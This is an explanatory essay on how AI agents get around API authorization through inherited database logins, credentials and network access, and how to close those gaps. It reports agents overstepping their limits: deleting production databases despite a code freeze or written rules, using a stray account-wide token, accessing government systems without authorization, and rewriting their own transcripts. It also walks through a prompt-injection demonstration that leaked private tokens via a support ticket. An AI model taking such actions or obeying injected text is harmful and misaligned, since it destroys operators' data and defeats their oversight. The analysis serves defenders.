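# Bypass paths in AI agent deployments: how database credentials and network access get around API authorization, and how to close the gaps

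## What an API check guarantees, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs tools for it. The model itself only produces text. To look something up or make a change, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the values to use. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Some tools do one narrow thing, such as fetching an order by its number. Others are much broader. A shell, for example, is a command line from which the agent can start any program on the machine. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that giving an agent more authority makes it both more useful and riskier.

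Many tools work through an application programming interface (API), the set of operations that a service offers to other programs. Before performing an operation, the service must establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether that caller may have what it asks for (authorization). In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authority, and also made it the unit of accountability.

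A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of authority. Many credentials work for anyone who presents them. They resemble the "capability" in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, an unforgeable ticket that serves as incontestable proof of the presenter's right to an object. A program that can read such a credential can therefore use it, even for purposes its owner didn't intend. A service account is a login that belongs to a program and that all the program's users share. The login identifies the calling program but not the person behind the request.

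An API check is code in a service that decides whether a caller may perform a requested operation. If the code is correct, unauthorized requests that reach the check have no effect. This guarantee offers little protection if the caller can get the same data or cause the same action without passing the check. Any way of doing so is a bypass path, and agents often work in environments where bypass paths exist.

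### A refund along three paths

A hypothetical online shop has an AI customer support agent that can refund up to $100 on its own through the shop's refund API. Larger refunds need a human supervisor's approval. The API confirms that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it, and that the amount is either within the limit or covered by an approval. It then writes a row marked "approved" to the refunds table in the shop's database. Every hour, a background program called the payout job reads the approved rows and, without human involvement, instructs an outside payment provider to return the money.

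The agent also has a shell for investigating failed orders. Whoever set up the shell copied in the application's configuration file, which contains the application's database login and the shop's payment provider key. The agent therefore holds three credentials, but its designers meant it to use only one of them for refunds.

| Path | Credential the agent presents | What the far end checks | $80 refund | $950 refund without approval |
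|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund API | The agent's own API token | The order, earlier refunds, the amount, the approval | Goes through | Waits for a supervisor |
| Database | The application's database login | Whether this login may write to the refunds table | Goes through at the next payout | Goes through at the next payout |
| Payment provider | The shop's payment key | Whether the key is valid and the original payment covers the amount | Goes through, and the shop's refunds table has no record of it | Goes through, and the shop's refunds table has no record of it |

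The database and the payment provider both perform their checks correctly, and nobody has forged a credential or exploited a software fault. The database accepts the application's login because the refund API needs it to write refunds. The provider accepts the shop's key because the shop may return its own customers' money. Neither system enforces the $100 limit, which exists only in the refund API's code.

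The $80 column shows why such an arrangement can last. The shop's policy permits an $80 refund, so the result usually looks right whichever path the refund took, even though on the two side paths the refund API never confirmed that the order hadn't already been refunded. Saltzer and Schroeder observed more generally that mistakes that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because people seldom try those paths in normal use.

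A flaw in the API's rule is a separate problem from a side path around the API, and fixing one does not fix the other. For example, if the refund API has no daily limit on total refunds, an agent could obtain twelve $80 refunds in a row, $960 in all, and each would pass the check.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The underlying principle is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the United States Air Force on sharing one computer among people with different security clearances. Until then, the usual defence had been a barrier around the machine and its users. That fails against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs, because that user is already inside. The panel concluded that the control had to sit in the process that runs those programs and limit each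 program's references to those its user was authorized to make.

Anderson's name for this idea is the reference monitor: a comparison of every reference, by any program to any program, data or device, with a list of authorized types of reference. The hardware and software that put it into practice form the reference validation mechanism. A table can express the list, with a row for each subject (a user or program that makes requests), a column for each object (a file, device or program that receives them), and in each cell the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson sets three requirements:

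- The mechanism must be tamper proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness somebody can assure.

The requirement that the mechanism always be invoked has a consequence that matters for agents. Anderson reasons that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper proof and small enough to analyse. The study applies this to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the period. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with this confinement switched off. Counting the whole operating system as part of the mechanism would not justify the design, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse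 completely.

In the shop, the shell can write to the refunds table without going through the refund API's check, so by Anderson's standard it is part of the mechanism that enforces the $100 limit. It would therefore have to be tamperproof and small enough to test completely, but a language model that reads customers' messages and can run arbitrary programs meets neither requirement.

Anderson also describes a case in which an application-level check would have been enough on the machines of 1972. A query system could be secure, apart from the risk of a trap door planted by its builders, if it checked every reference to the database and if its users had only the query facilities and could not use them, or the system, for general programming. An agent that can only call the refund API resembles a user of that query system. Giving the agent a shell allows general programming, which breaks the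 second condition even though the refund API is unchanged.

Anderson lists preconditions that the reference monitor does not itself provide, including positive identification of all users at all times, physical security and protected communications. The shop also breaks the identification precondition, because the refund service and the agent's shell use the same database login. That login alone does not identify which refunds passed the check.

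Saltzer and Schroeder turned the requirement into a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also wrote that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that it gives reason to distrust reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

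"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. An API check is a guard. The wall is what the paper calls a protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data in which only the subsystem's own programs can access the data directly, and outsiders can call those programs only at specified entry points. Such a subsystem can enforce any rule that can be programmed, including a $100 limit with supervisor approval. The refund API has the entry points of a protected subsystem but lacks exclusive access to the data.

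### When an effect is possible

The three paths in the table have a common structure, and writing it down gives a way to find other paths. Call the system that would carry out an effect the far end. Let *K* be the set of credentials that the agent holds. An effect *e* is possible for the agent under this condition:

> possible(*e*) ⇔ there is a far end *f* with route(*f*) and [ open(*f*, *e*) or some *k* in *K* with accepts(*f*, *k*, *e*) ]

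Here route(*f*) means that requests from the agent's environment can arrive at *f*; open(*f*, *e*) means that *f* performs *e* without asking for a credential; and accepts(*f*, *k*, *e*) means that *f* performs *e* for whoever presents *k*. The gap is what remains when one subtracts the policy:

> gap = { *e* : possible(*e*) } − permitted

Suppose an agent attempts a $950 refund that no supervisor has approved. The agent can reach the refund API, but the API won't accept its token for this refund without an approval, which only a supervisor can issue. The agent can also reach the database, which accepts the application's login, and that alone makes the refund possible. Because the policy does not permit this refund, it falls in the gap. An $80 refund through the database also uses a bypass path, but if the order qualifies for a refund, the policy permits it and it adds nothing to the gap.

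*K* has to include credentials the agent can obtain, as well as those it starts with. If a database table stores a key for another service, an agent with the database login can get that key, so the calculation must be repeated with the key added to *K*. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about file access. To find out whether a user could read a file, one must ask whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of people who have access, and whether he may change who controls that list. The analysis of routes and acceptance rules must likewise include changes the agent can make if it has permission to edit a firewall or grant database privileges. A route may also be entirely local, as when the database runs on the same machine as the shell.

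The condition depends only on whether an agent could take a path, however likely it is to do so. It applies equally to a model that makes an honest mistake, one that has been manipulated and one that is hostile.

The repairs follow from the terms of the condition. An effect is possible if any far end satisfies the bracketed part and has a route, so to make it impossible one must break the condition at every far end. At each of them, there are three things to change:

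- What the agent holds. If the shop takes the payment key out of the shell, the provider rejects the agent's requests.
- What the far end accepts. The shop could give the agent a database login that may read orders and may not write refunds, or it could make the database itself apply the rule about approvals.
- Which routes exist. The shop could stop the shell's network traffic from reaching the payment provider.

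The formula shows what each repair misses. Removing credentials doesn't protect a service that requires none, such as an internal service that trusts any caller on its own network. Cutting the shell's route to the payment provider removes one bypass path but leaves the $950 refund in the gap, because a row in the refunds table still leads to a payment through the payout job, which has its own route to the provider and its own copy of the key.

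The policy owner can also shrink the gap by permitting more effects. This makes sense for some, such as reading a public price list, and needs no engineering. Subtracting in the opposite direction is also useful, because it finds effects that the policy permits but no path allows. These are tasks the agent can no longer do, and a careless repair creates many of them.

### How recent designs treat the assumption

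Several authorization designs for agents published in 2026 make the check itself much stronger than the shop's. They rely on complete mediation but mostly leave others to provide it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the delay between an agent reading an approval and submitting the request that relies on it, during which the approver may withdraw the approval. The paper proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification at the moment the effect becomes durable. For the $950 refund, this could mean that the supervisor's approval is still live, the facts behind it (such as the state of the order) have not changed, any step it depended on is finished, it names exactly this order and amount, and nobody has cancelled the session making the request. A single justification must meet all of these conditions. The component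 that makes the effect durable, which the paper calls the "sink", must validate the justification in the same indivisible step as the write.

Santos-Grueiro proves that this works, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the model, every recorded commit has a valid justification, provided that the run begins with an empty commit log, each commit is one indivisible step, and no write bypasses the sink. Santos-Grueiro shows that the last condition, the mediation assumption, is necessary by giving a counterexample in which a write outside the sink permits a commit that no valid justification covers. Effects that bypass the sink are therefore listed as outside the guarantee. If the shop adopted commit-time authorization in its refund service but left the database login in the shell, the theorem would not apply to the shop, because the login would allow writes outside the sink.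 In the coding tasks that Santos-Grueiro used to test agents, by contrast, the protected repository was outside the agent's sandbox.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places the decision in a proxy between the agent's tools and the systems behind them, a design it calls out-of-band policy enforcement. The data's owner sets a ceiling on what may pass, and a second policy can narrow it for a particular agent. The paper's objection to ordinary credentials applies well to the shop: a credential "says what is reachable, not what belongs to this assignment." The gap follows almost directly from the paper's formal model. If *T*(*C*) is the set of exchanges that credential *C* allows, and *T*(*Π*) the set that the policy plan allows, then complete mediation requires every exchange that occurs to be in both sets. In this design the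 credential stays behind the proxy. If the agent instead has a copy of it and a route around the proxy, only *T*(*C*) limits exchanges on that route, and the gap for that credential is the set of exchanges in *T*(*C*) but outside *T*(*Π*). The paper includes complete mediation in the first of the five conditions for its theorems and declares paths that bypass mediation out of scope.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a design that issues permits for actions and protects only those sinks that demand a valid permit. Its test program includes a negative control, a case meant to fail, that models a direct alternate path to the effect. With mediation disabled, the effect occurred even though every receipt and permit mechanism on the normal path still worked correctly. The demonstration is small and contains no language model, but it shows that correct behavior on the normal path is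 not evidence that an alternate path is protected.

A proof can legitimately assume mediation. The designer of a sink or proxy cannot know which other logins a company will later make available to the agent, and the counterexample shows that a theorem guaranteeing safety without this assumption would be false. Stating the assumption explicitly also tells the people who deploy the system exactly what they still have to provide.

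Nobody can confirm from inside the service that refunds can only go through the API. Engineers can test much of what a refund service promises by submitting an excessive refund or withdrawing an approval halfway through a request, but these tests don't reveal a database login in a shell on another machine. A refund made directly in the database also leaves no entry in the refund API's log. It can easily happen that no one is responsible for finding this gap. One team at the shop may own the API, another the database and a third the machines on which agents run, and each may do its own job properly while the shell holds all three credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing narrowly on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole, and machine-checked authorization carries the same risk.

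*ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, lists what the requirement covers in practice: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls through a vendor's software library, programs started from a shell, and background workers. It also states that its own research interface does not meet the requirement against an attacker who holds the interface's token. If a prototype built with the requirement in mind can fall short, there is little reason to assume that an ordinary deployment meets it when its configuration file was inherited from an older application.

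Ciliberto and colleagues build more of the duty into the design. Their agent runs inside a sandbox, the Airlock, and can reach the outside world only through the tools named in a formal contract. The Airlock holds anything sensitive. In their travel-booking example, the agent never receives the contents of a passport and can only request a tool that sends the document and records the recipient. The parties verify beforehand which software the Airlock is running. The design still assumes isolation, but only for one system, which people can examine before anybody chooses an agent. At the shop, the Airlock would hold the payment key and the database login, and the agent could reach nothing beyond the contract's tools. Somebody must first describe every tool the agent needs in a formal model and write the contract, which the researchers acknowledge is a substantial task.

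## How a direct database login skips the application's checks

Many applications keep their data in a database, a separate program that stores tables and answers queries from any client with a valid login. The application, rather than each user, logs in to the database, and its code determines what to request on the user's behalf.

Suppose a customer of the shop wants to change the delivery address of order 5120. The website's order service handles the request in six steps:

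1. It reads the session cookie that the browser sent and finds that it belongs to customer 8812.
2. It confirms that customer 8812 placed order 5120.
3. It confirms that the parcel has not left the warehouse.
4. If the order is worth more than $500, it requires an employee's approval, because redirecting expensive goods is a common fraud.
5. It confirms that the shop delivers to the new country and that the postcode has the right form.
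6. It instructs the database to replace the address of order 5120, and writes the customer, the change and any approval to its own log.

For the sixth step, the order service uses the application's database login, which the refund API also uses. The database confirms that this login may change the orders table, then makes the change. The instruction contains no session cookie, customer number or approval, so the database would make the same change even if the first five steps had never happened.

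This arrangement is called the service-account pattern. It lets an application keep a few database connections open and reuse them for thousands of customers, which is faster than logging in for every request, and nobody has to create a database account for each customer. The pattern works as long as the application is the only program that uses the login. If an agent uses it too, the agent's queries skip most of the order service's checks.

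| | Through the order service | With the login alone |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The session shows which customer is asking | The name of the shared login |
| Business limits | No change after the parcel has left | Any order, at any time |
| Approval | An employee approves changes to orders over $500 | None |
| Input validation | The shop delivers to the address | The value has the right data type and meets any constraints that the database's designers declared |
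| Audit record | The customer, the change and the approver | At most, a list of instructions under the shared login |

Reading data through a direct login also skips the application's checks. When the order service shows customers their past orders, it requests only the rows that belong to them, but its login may read everyone's. An agent with that login could list every customer's name and address in one query. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, does not log individual queries by default.

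None of this requires bad intentions. If an employee asks the agent to correct a misspelled street, the agent may well update the row directly, because that takes one instruction. The new address is correct, but the parcel left yesterday. The order service would have rejected the change and reported the reason, but the direct update bypassed it.

### How agents come to hold database logins

Agents usually get database logins without anyone deciding that they should have them. One common source is environment variables, which are named values that the operating system attaches to a running program. Developers often use them to give an application its database password. When one program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of all these variables. An agent started from a terminal therefore inherits any database password in that session's variables, and so does every command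 the agent runs, even those that don't use the database.

Removing the variable from the agent's own environment may not be enough, because the agent may be able to read it from another process. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each in a fresh container (an isolated environment) on the researchers' own machines. Under all three, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including secrets such as API keys. When asked five times to read out such a secret, Codex CLI revealed it every time and Claude Code four times. Gemini CLI printed only a masked version, but the masking was the model's behavior and the surrounding software did not require it. A database password in a web application's environment would be just as exposed if the application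 and the agent ran under the same user account with no barrier between them.

These tests were part of a larger audit that treated agents as operating systems. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for counterparts in agents. They found counterparts with essentially the same meaning for 11 and none for 65, most of which were protections such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof logs. They classed another 26 as "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypasses. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder even in its most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all 45 runs of another experiment, a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) could write outside the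 project's folder if and only if its parent could.

For 84 of the audit's 116 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, which doesn't prove that none exists. The thirteen experiments covered 25 mechanisms on three products, with one model and no person present to approve actions. Each test with a real model had only five runs, and five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. These limits matter less for the environment-variable result than for the others, because it concerns what the operating system allows rather than how often a model does something.

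Configuration files are another source. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a security audit of nine virtual machines at a healthcare technology company, each running an AI agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The audit of 11 March 2026 found four problems of high severity, on three of the machines:

- On one machine, a shell start-up file contained 12 exported credentials, among them a GitHub access token and credentials for the cloud service that ran the model.
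- On the same machine, every user account could read the file that held all of the agent's stored credentials.
- A second machine had the same fault in its credentials file.
- On a third, a shell start-up file exported a key for the model service.

The other six machines had no findings above low severity. Automated procedures fixed all four high-severity problems on the day of the audit by removing the exported credentials and tightening the file permissions. Medium-severity findings, which concerned other configuration files in the agents' working folders, remained open.

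Maiti does not list a database login among the high-severity findings, so the audit shows only how credentials in general accumulate around agents. It covers one fleet on one date, Maiti worked on the fleet's security, and the scanner was another AI agent with administrative access to all nine machines. The audit is still useful because it shows how unevenly the problems were spread. A hardened machine image from February 2026 had already restricted one type of credentials file to its owner, yet readable credentials turned up in March. Maiti also reports that security settings differed from machine to machine, and in such a fleet, inspecting one agent's machine reveals little about which credentials another agent holds.

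Migration tools need a more powerful login than applications that only read and write rows. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column to a table. In PostgreSQL, generally only the role that owns a table can alter or drop it, so a migration tool needs a login with the owner's rights. The connection details often sit in a configuration file in the project's folder, where an agent working on the code will find them. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, cites a case in which a request about one field ended with an agent dropping 87 tables. The configuration file pointed at the production database, the live one that users depend on, and the tool had no check for that.

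Finally, an agent may use a login that it never sees. Some servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call external tools, offer database queries as a tool. *Supabase MCP Server*, the documentation of a third-party server for databases at the hosting company Supabase, lists a database password among its required environment variables and an administrative key among the optional ones. The server reads these values from its own configuration, so if several people or agents share one server, the database receives all their queries under the same account. An agent that can call the tool has all the authority of the login if the tool accepts any query. If the server runs under the same user account as the agent's shell, the finding on environment variables suggests that the agent could also read the password.

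### The Supabase demonstration of 2025

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an outsider could exploit such an arrangement (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the demonstration, a customer support system kept its data in Supabase, and a developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to look through support tickets.

Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes a database that three parties could access. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Row-level security, a set of rules that the database itself applies to decide which rows a role may read or change, enforced this restriction. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's agent connected through Supabase's MCP server with a key for the "service role", which is exempt from row-level security by design.

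The attacker in the demonstration was a customer who put instructions for the agent into a ticket. When the developer asked the agent for the latest tickets, it followed those instructions and copied the contents of a private table into a new message on the same ticket, where the attacker could read them. This technique is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat as data. The private table held integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, so a real attacker could have used them to access those services.

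The attacker's role never gained any rights. Row-level security would have denied that role access to the private table, but the attack worked because the agent ran the query under a role exempt from those rules. The attack was a demonstration in which no customer lost data. Supabase's September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, adds that nobody had reported a leak of Supabase customer data through MCP.

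Supabase also objected to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It wrote that the rules remain fully enforced, although the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rules stayed on for every role they covered, but the agent used a role they didn't cover. Turning on row-level security is therefore not enough, and defenders also have to find out which role the agent uses.

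Supabase had already tried to stop the model from following such instructions. Its server wrapped query results in a warning not to follow any commands in them, and its engineers had tested this on less capable models, which follow injected instructions more often. The company concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

A restriction in the database itself is firmer. According to Supabase's setup instructions, the server in read-only mode runs queries as a database user that cannot write. The company recommends this mode, but whoever sets up the connection has to select it. It would have stopped the demonstrated attack at its last step, because the agent could not have written the stolen tokens into the ticket. Willison considered the risk enormous even with read-only access, and Supabase still called prompt injection the number one concern in that mode. The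 agent can still read the private table, and if it can also send email or fetch web pages, it can use those to pass on what it read. Supabase's main advice was never to connect AI agents directly to production data.

### The confused deputy

The demonstration is an instance of a much older problem, which Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's deputy was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, which allowed it.

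A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for the benefit of someone who lacks it. No permission check fails, because the deputy has the required permission and the system cannot determine on whose behalf it is acting. Li and colleagues describe prompt injection as this kind of problem, in which untrusted input induces a process with the user's authority to use that authority.

Any application with a service account is a deputy, because it holds a login that can change every order and acts for customers who may change only their own. In the first five steps of the address change, the order service avoids confusion by establishing whose request it is handling and limiting its use of the login accordingly. An agent with the same login has no such steps. It is also easier to confuse than a compiler, because the developer's request and the customer's message reach the model as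 one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text.

One remedy is to require each request to carry its own authority. If Hardy's user had needed to give the compiler the right to write to the debugging file, the user could not have given it that right for the billing file. In the Supabase example, the agent would have to process a customer's ticket with the customer's rights, so the query on the private table would fail. Checking the query itself is less useful, because the developer might have a good reason to run the same query.

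### Two accidental deletions

An agent's permissions can also lead to damage when nobody is trying to misuse them. Madden mentions that in July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period in which a team has agreed to make no changes. The agent was still able to delete data, so the database's permissions evidently didn't enforce the freeze. A team that wants a freeze to bind an agent has to revoke the agent's write access until the freeze ends.

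A better-documented accident happened a year later, on 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had given Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working through the coding agent Claude Code, access to the production Supabase database of a personal project. According to Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the developer had also allowed the agent to explore the code, run commands and repair problems in the database's structure and content on its own.

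The deletion happened through Prisma, a toolkit for defining and querying databases. To work out what a migration should change, earlier versions of Prisma used a second, disposable database called the shadow database. At the start of each run, Prisma emptied it without a confirmation prompt, then replayed the project's whole migration history in it. On some hosting services Prisma could not create this database itself, so the user had to supply the address of one, and the agent supplied the address of the production database.

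Prisma therefore cleared all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from out-of-date migrations. Antipov lists the losses as almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 configurations for comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables were missing after the rebuild because the old migrations did not include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the content could be restored or rebuilt from backups and other copies. These details come largely from the developer's own Reddit post, so they are one person's account.

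The developer had made the production login available to the agent, so no stolen credential was involved. The accident also does not quite fit the pattern of the confused deputy. A database address of this kind normally includes the user name and password, so the agent gave Prisma both the target and the authority to change it. Making each request carry its own authority would not have helped, since the agent had the authority and attached it to the wrong request. If the login had lacked the right to drop tables in production, Prisma's attempt to empty the database would have ended in an error message.

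Antipov blames the access the developer had granted, which had no isolation, no restricted role and no manual confirmation. Madden, writing for the company that makes Prisma, blames such losses on the tools and presents Prisma 8 as the solution. It has no reset command and no shadow database, and it will not run a migration on a database that is not at that migration's starting point. These changes would have prevented this accident, but they are still checks inside a tool. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the login from connecting directly and running any command. Like the order service's six steps, Prisma's safeguards work only for requests that pass through them.

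An agent can also delete a database without logging in to it. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, through the hosting provider's API.

### Why misuse with a valid login looks legitimate

As with the shop's refunds, the database's own checks allowed the operations in both cases. Pomerium says the Supabase demonstration violated no database permissions. In the Prisma accident, a migration tool cleared and recreated tables, as it did on every normal run, using a login that allowed this. A monitoring system that alerts on failed logins or refused queries would not have raised an alarm in either case.

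Some clues can still help distinguish an agent's connections from the application's. The database can record the network address of each connection, which would differ if the agent's shell runs on a separate machine from the application, but not if they share one. Clients can also report a program name when they connect, but they choose the name themselves. The agent's queries may look unusual, since an application tends to repeat a few hundred fixed queries while an agent writes new ones. But developers investigating a fault also write new queries, often using the same login.

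The agent's own record of its session is weaker evidence than it seems. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their transcripts when running in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. All three products tested also accepted a forged entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a saved session. In the Prisma accident, the developer learned what had happened because the agent reported it candidly, but a security team's audit cannot rely on every agent to do so.

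Giving the agent its own database login would help even if its permissions stayed the same, because the database's log, if enabled, could then distinguish the agent's commands from the application's. The log still would not show which person had asked the agent to act, or whether a customer's message had prompted the action.

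## How ordinary network access reaches what the API refuses

An agent without a database login can still get around an API check if its shell can send requests over the network. Most services accept web requests, which consist of an address, a method (such as reading or deleting), usually a credential, and often a body with further details. A standard web client is a small program that sends whatever request its user describes and prints the reply. Most developers' machines have one because developers use it to test services and download files.

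If the shell has a web client, the model can use it to call every web service that the machine can reach, and it chooses every part of the request. The shop's refund tool, by comparison, sends one kind of request to one address with one credential, and the model supplies only the order number and the amount.

Operators often restrict an agent by listing the tools it may call. Suppose the shop gives its agent the shell and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, but not a tool that deletes servers at the hosting provider. The model can't call the deletion tool, but that tool only turns the model's values into a web request, and the agent can send an identical request from the shell if it has a suitable credential. The list of tools doesn't change the credentials in *K* or the routes, so the deletion remains possible.

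Filtering shell commands helps somewhat, mostly against a model that makes the forbidden request directly. The filter checks only the text of a command, so it can miss the same request when a script sends it, or when a program contacts the service as part of another job. Uninstalling the web client has a similar weakness, since Python, for example, has built-in networking functions, and few teams would remove Python from a coding agent.

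A request sent directly from the shell to the refund API still has to pass that API's check. It skips only the checks in the refund tool, such as a prompt that asks an employee to confirm. To avoid the API check as well, the agent must reach another destination that can produce the same effect.

### Four kinds of destination

Many companies run internal services that require no credential, because the designers assumed that only the company's own programs could reach them. For example, the shop's order service might use an internal email service that sends any text to any customer from the shop's address. The order service determines who should get a message, but an agent whose shell is on the same network can bypass it by sending a request directly to the email service.

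A service can also require a credential and still trust too many callers. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe an October 2026 attack on their company, Railway, which hosts applications and databases. An outsider exploited an unknown flaw in the servers that build customers' software and read a credential there. Railway had intended this credential only for completing builds, such as by uploading the finished product, but an internal installation of Temporal, a system that schedules background tasks, accepted it as proof of a trusted client. The attacker could then read the stored histories of some other builds, including variables passed to them.

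The attacker needed a software flaw to get the credential, but then sent Temporal requests of a kind it was set up to answer. According to Cooper and colleagues, the attacker had first tried the credential on various other systems without success, which suggests that some of them distinguished a build server from a trusted client. Railway then replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could reach.

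**Management APIs.** A hosting or cloud provider usually offers a management API that customers use to create, change and delete servers, storage and databases. These operations don't go through the application. Even if the shop's agent has a database login that cannot drop tables, a request to the management API could delete the disk that stores them. Another request could replace the refund service with a version that has no $100 limit. Management APIs check credentials, so these requests succeed only if the agent's credential permits them. That credential often has broad permissions because the scripts that set up and update a company's systems need them.

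**Cloud metadata services** issue credentials to programs on a rented virtual machine. These programs often need the provider's other services, such as file storage, but a long-lived key on disk would be easy to leak. The customer instead assigns the machine a role with certain permissions. Programs on the machine can then send a web request to a fixed local address and receive a temporary credential for that role. The service requires no proof of authority beyond the request coming from the machine.

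For a machine that runs one application, this is safer than a key in a configuration file. But if an agent's shell runs on the same machine, the metadata service generally can't distinguish the shell's requests from the application's. Even if a team removes every key from the agent's files and environment variables, the agent can still get one from the metadata service and request another when it expires. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service requires a caller to obtain a session token first. This stops many attacks in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an address, but a shell can easily request the token and then the key.

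The harm depends on the role's permissions. The agent gains little from a role that can only read a folder of product images, but if the role can administer the whole cloud account, the agent can use the credential at the provider's management API. Rules on outgoing traffic can block the agent from reaching the metadata address.

A service may have more than one interface, such as a website and an API, or a current API and an older one that some customers still use. If the interfaces apply different checks, a caller can choose the one with the weakest checks.

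OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account of each site. One site has a public crime map that belongs to the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. The map's web page supplies credentials that a visitor's browser uses for requests to an API, and someone who clicks on the map can request only what its controls offer. OpenAI's model made API requests through the map tool, and the system returned application configuration, operational jobs and logs. The model did not access individuals' crime records. Evidently, the API would return more than the map's controls let a visitor request.

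A direct request to a second interface can also be harmless. According to the same account, OpenAI's agents directly queried the data behind charts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but the material they downloaded appears to have been public. Their separate attempts to get past access controls failed. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI is unsure how much of that information should have been accessible. Without a stated policy, nobody can determine whether such a request falls in the gap.

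The same review found that a model had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, but this was a different problem, apparently caused by a flaw in the server's software. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface. The agency later confirmed a vulnerability.

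### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that rental companies, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent used the management API of PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The API was a second interface with weaker safeguards than Railway's dashboard, where customers could delete the same storage but had time to change their minds.

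PocketOS founder Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's account after the recovery. The two accounts agree on how the deletion happened.

On Friday, 24 April 2026, the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent used it to send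 one request to Railway's API, which accepted the token and deleted the production volume. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

The agent was assigned only staging work, and its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Neither the assignment nor the rules affected what Railway's API would accept. Crane calls such rules advisory and argues that enforcement has to be in the API, the token system or the code that performs destructive operations.

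When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model produces such an explanation after the event and may just be writing something plausible. The request and the token's authority are better established because Railway confirms both.

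### What the token allowed

Crane thought of the token as a domain token because he had made it for managing domains, but Railway's API did not restrict it to that purpose. Abdelwahab explains that the token had account scope, the broadest Railway offers, which covers everything in every workspace the user belongs to. Customers could also create tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and could restrict a project token to one environment. A fourth option lets users grant specific permissions to third-party applications.

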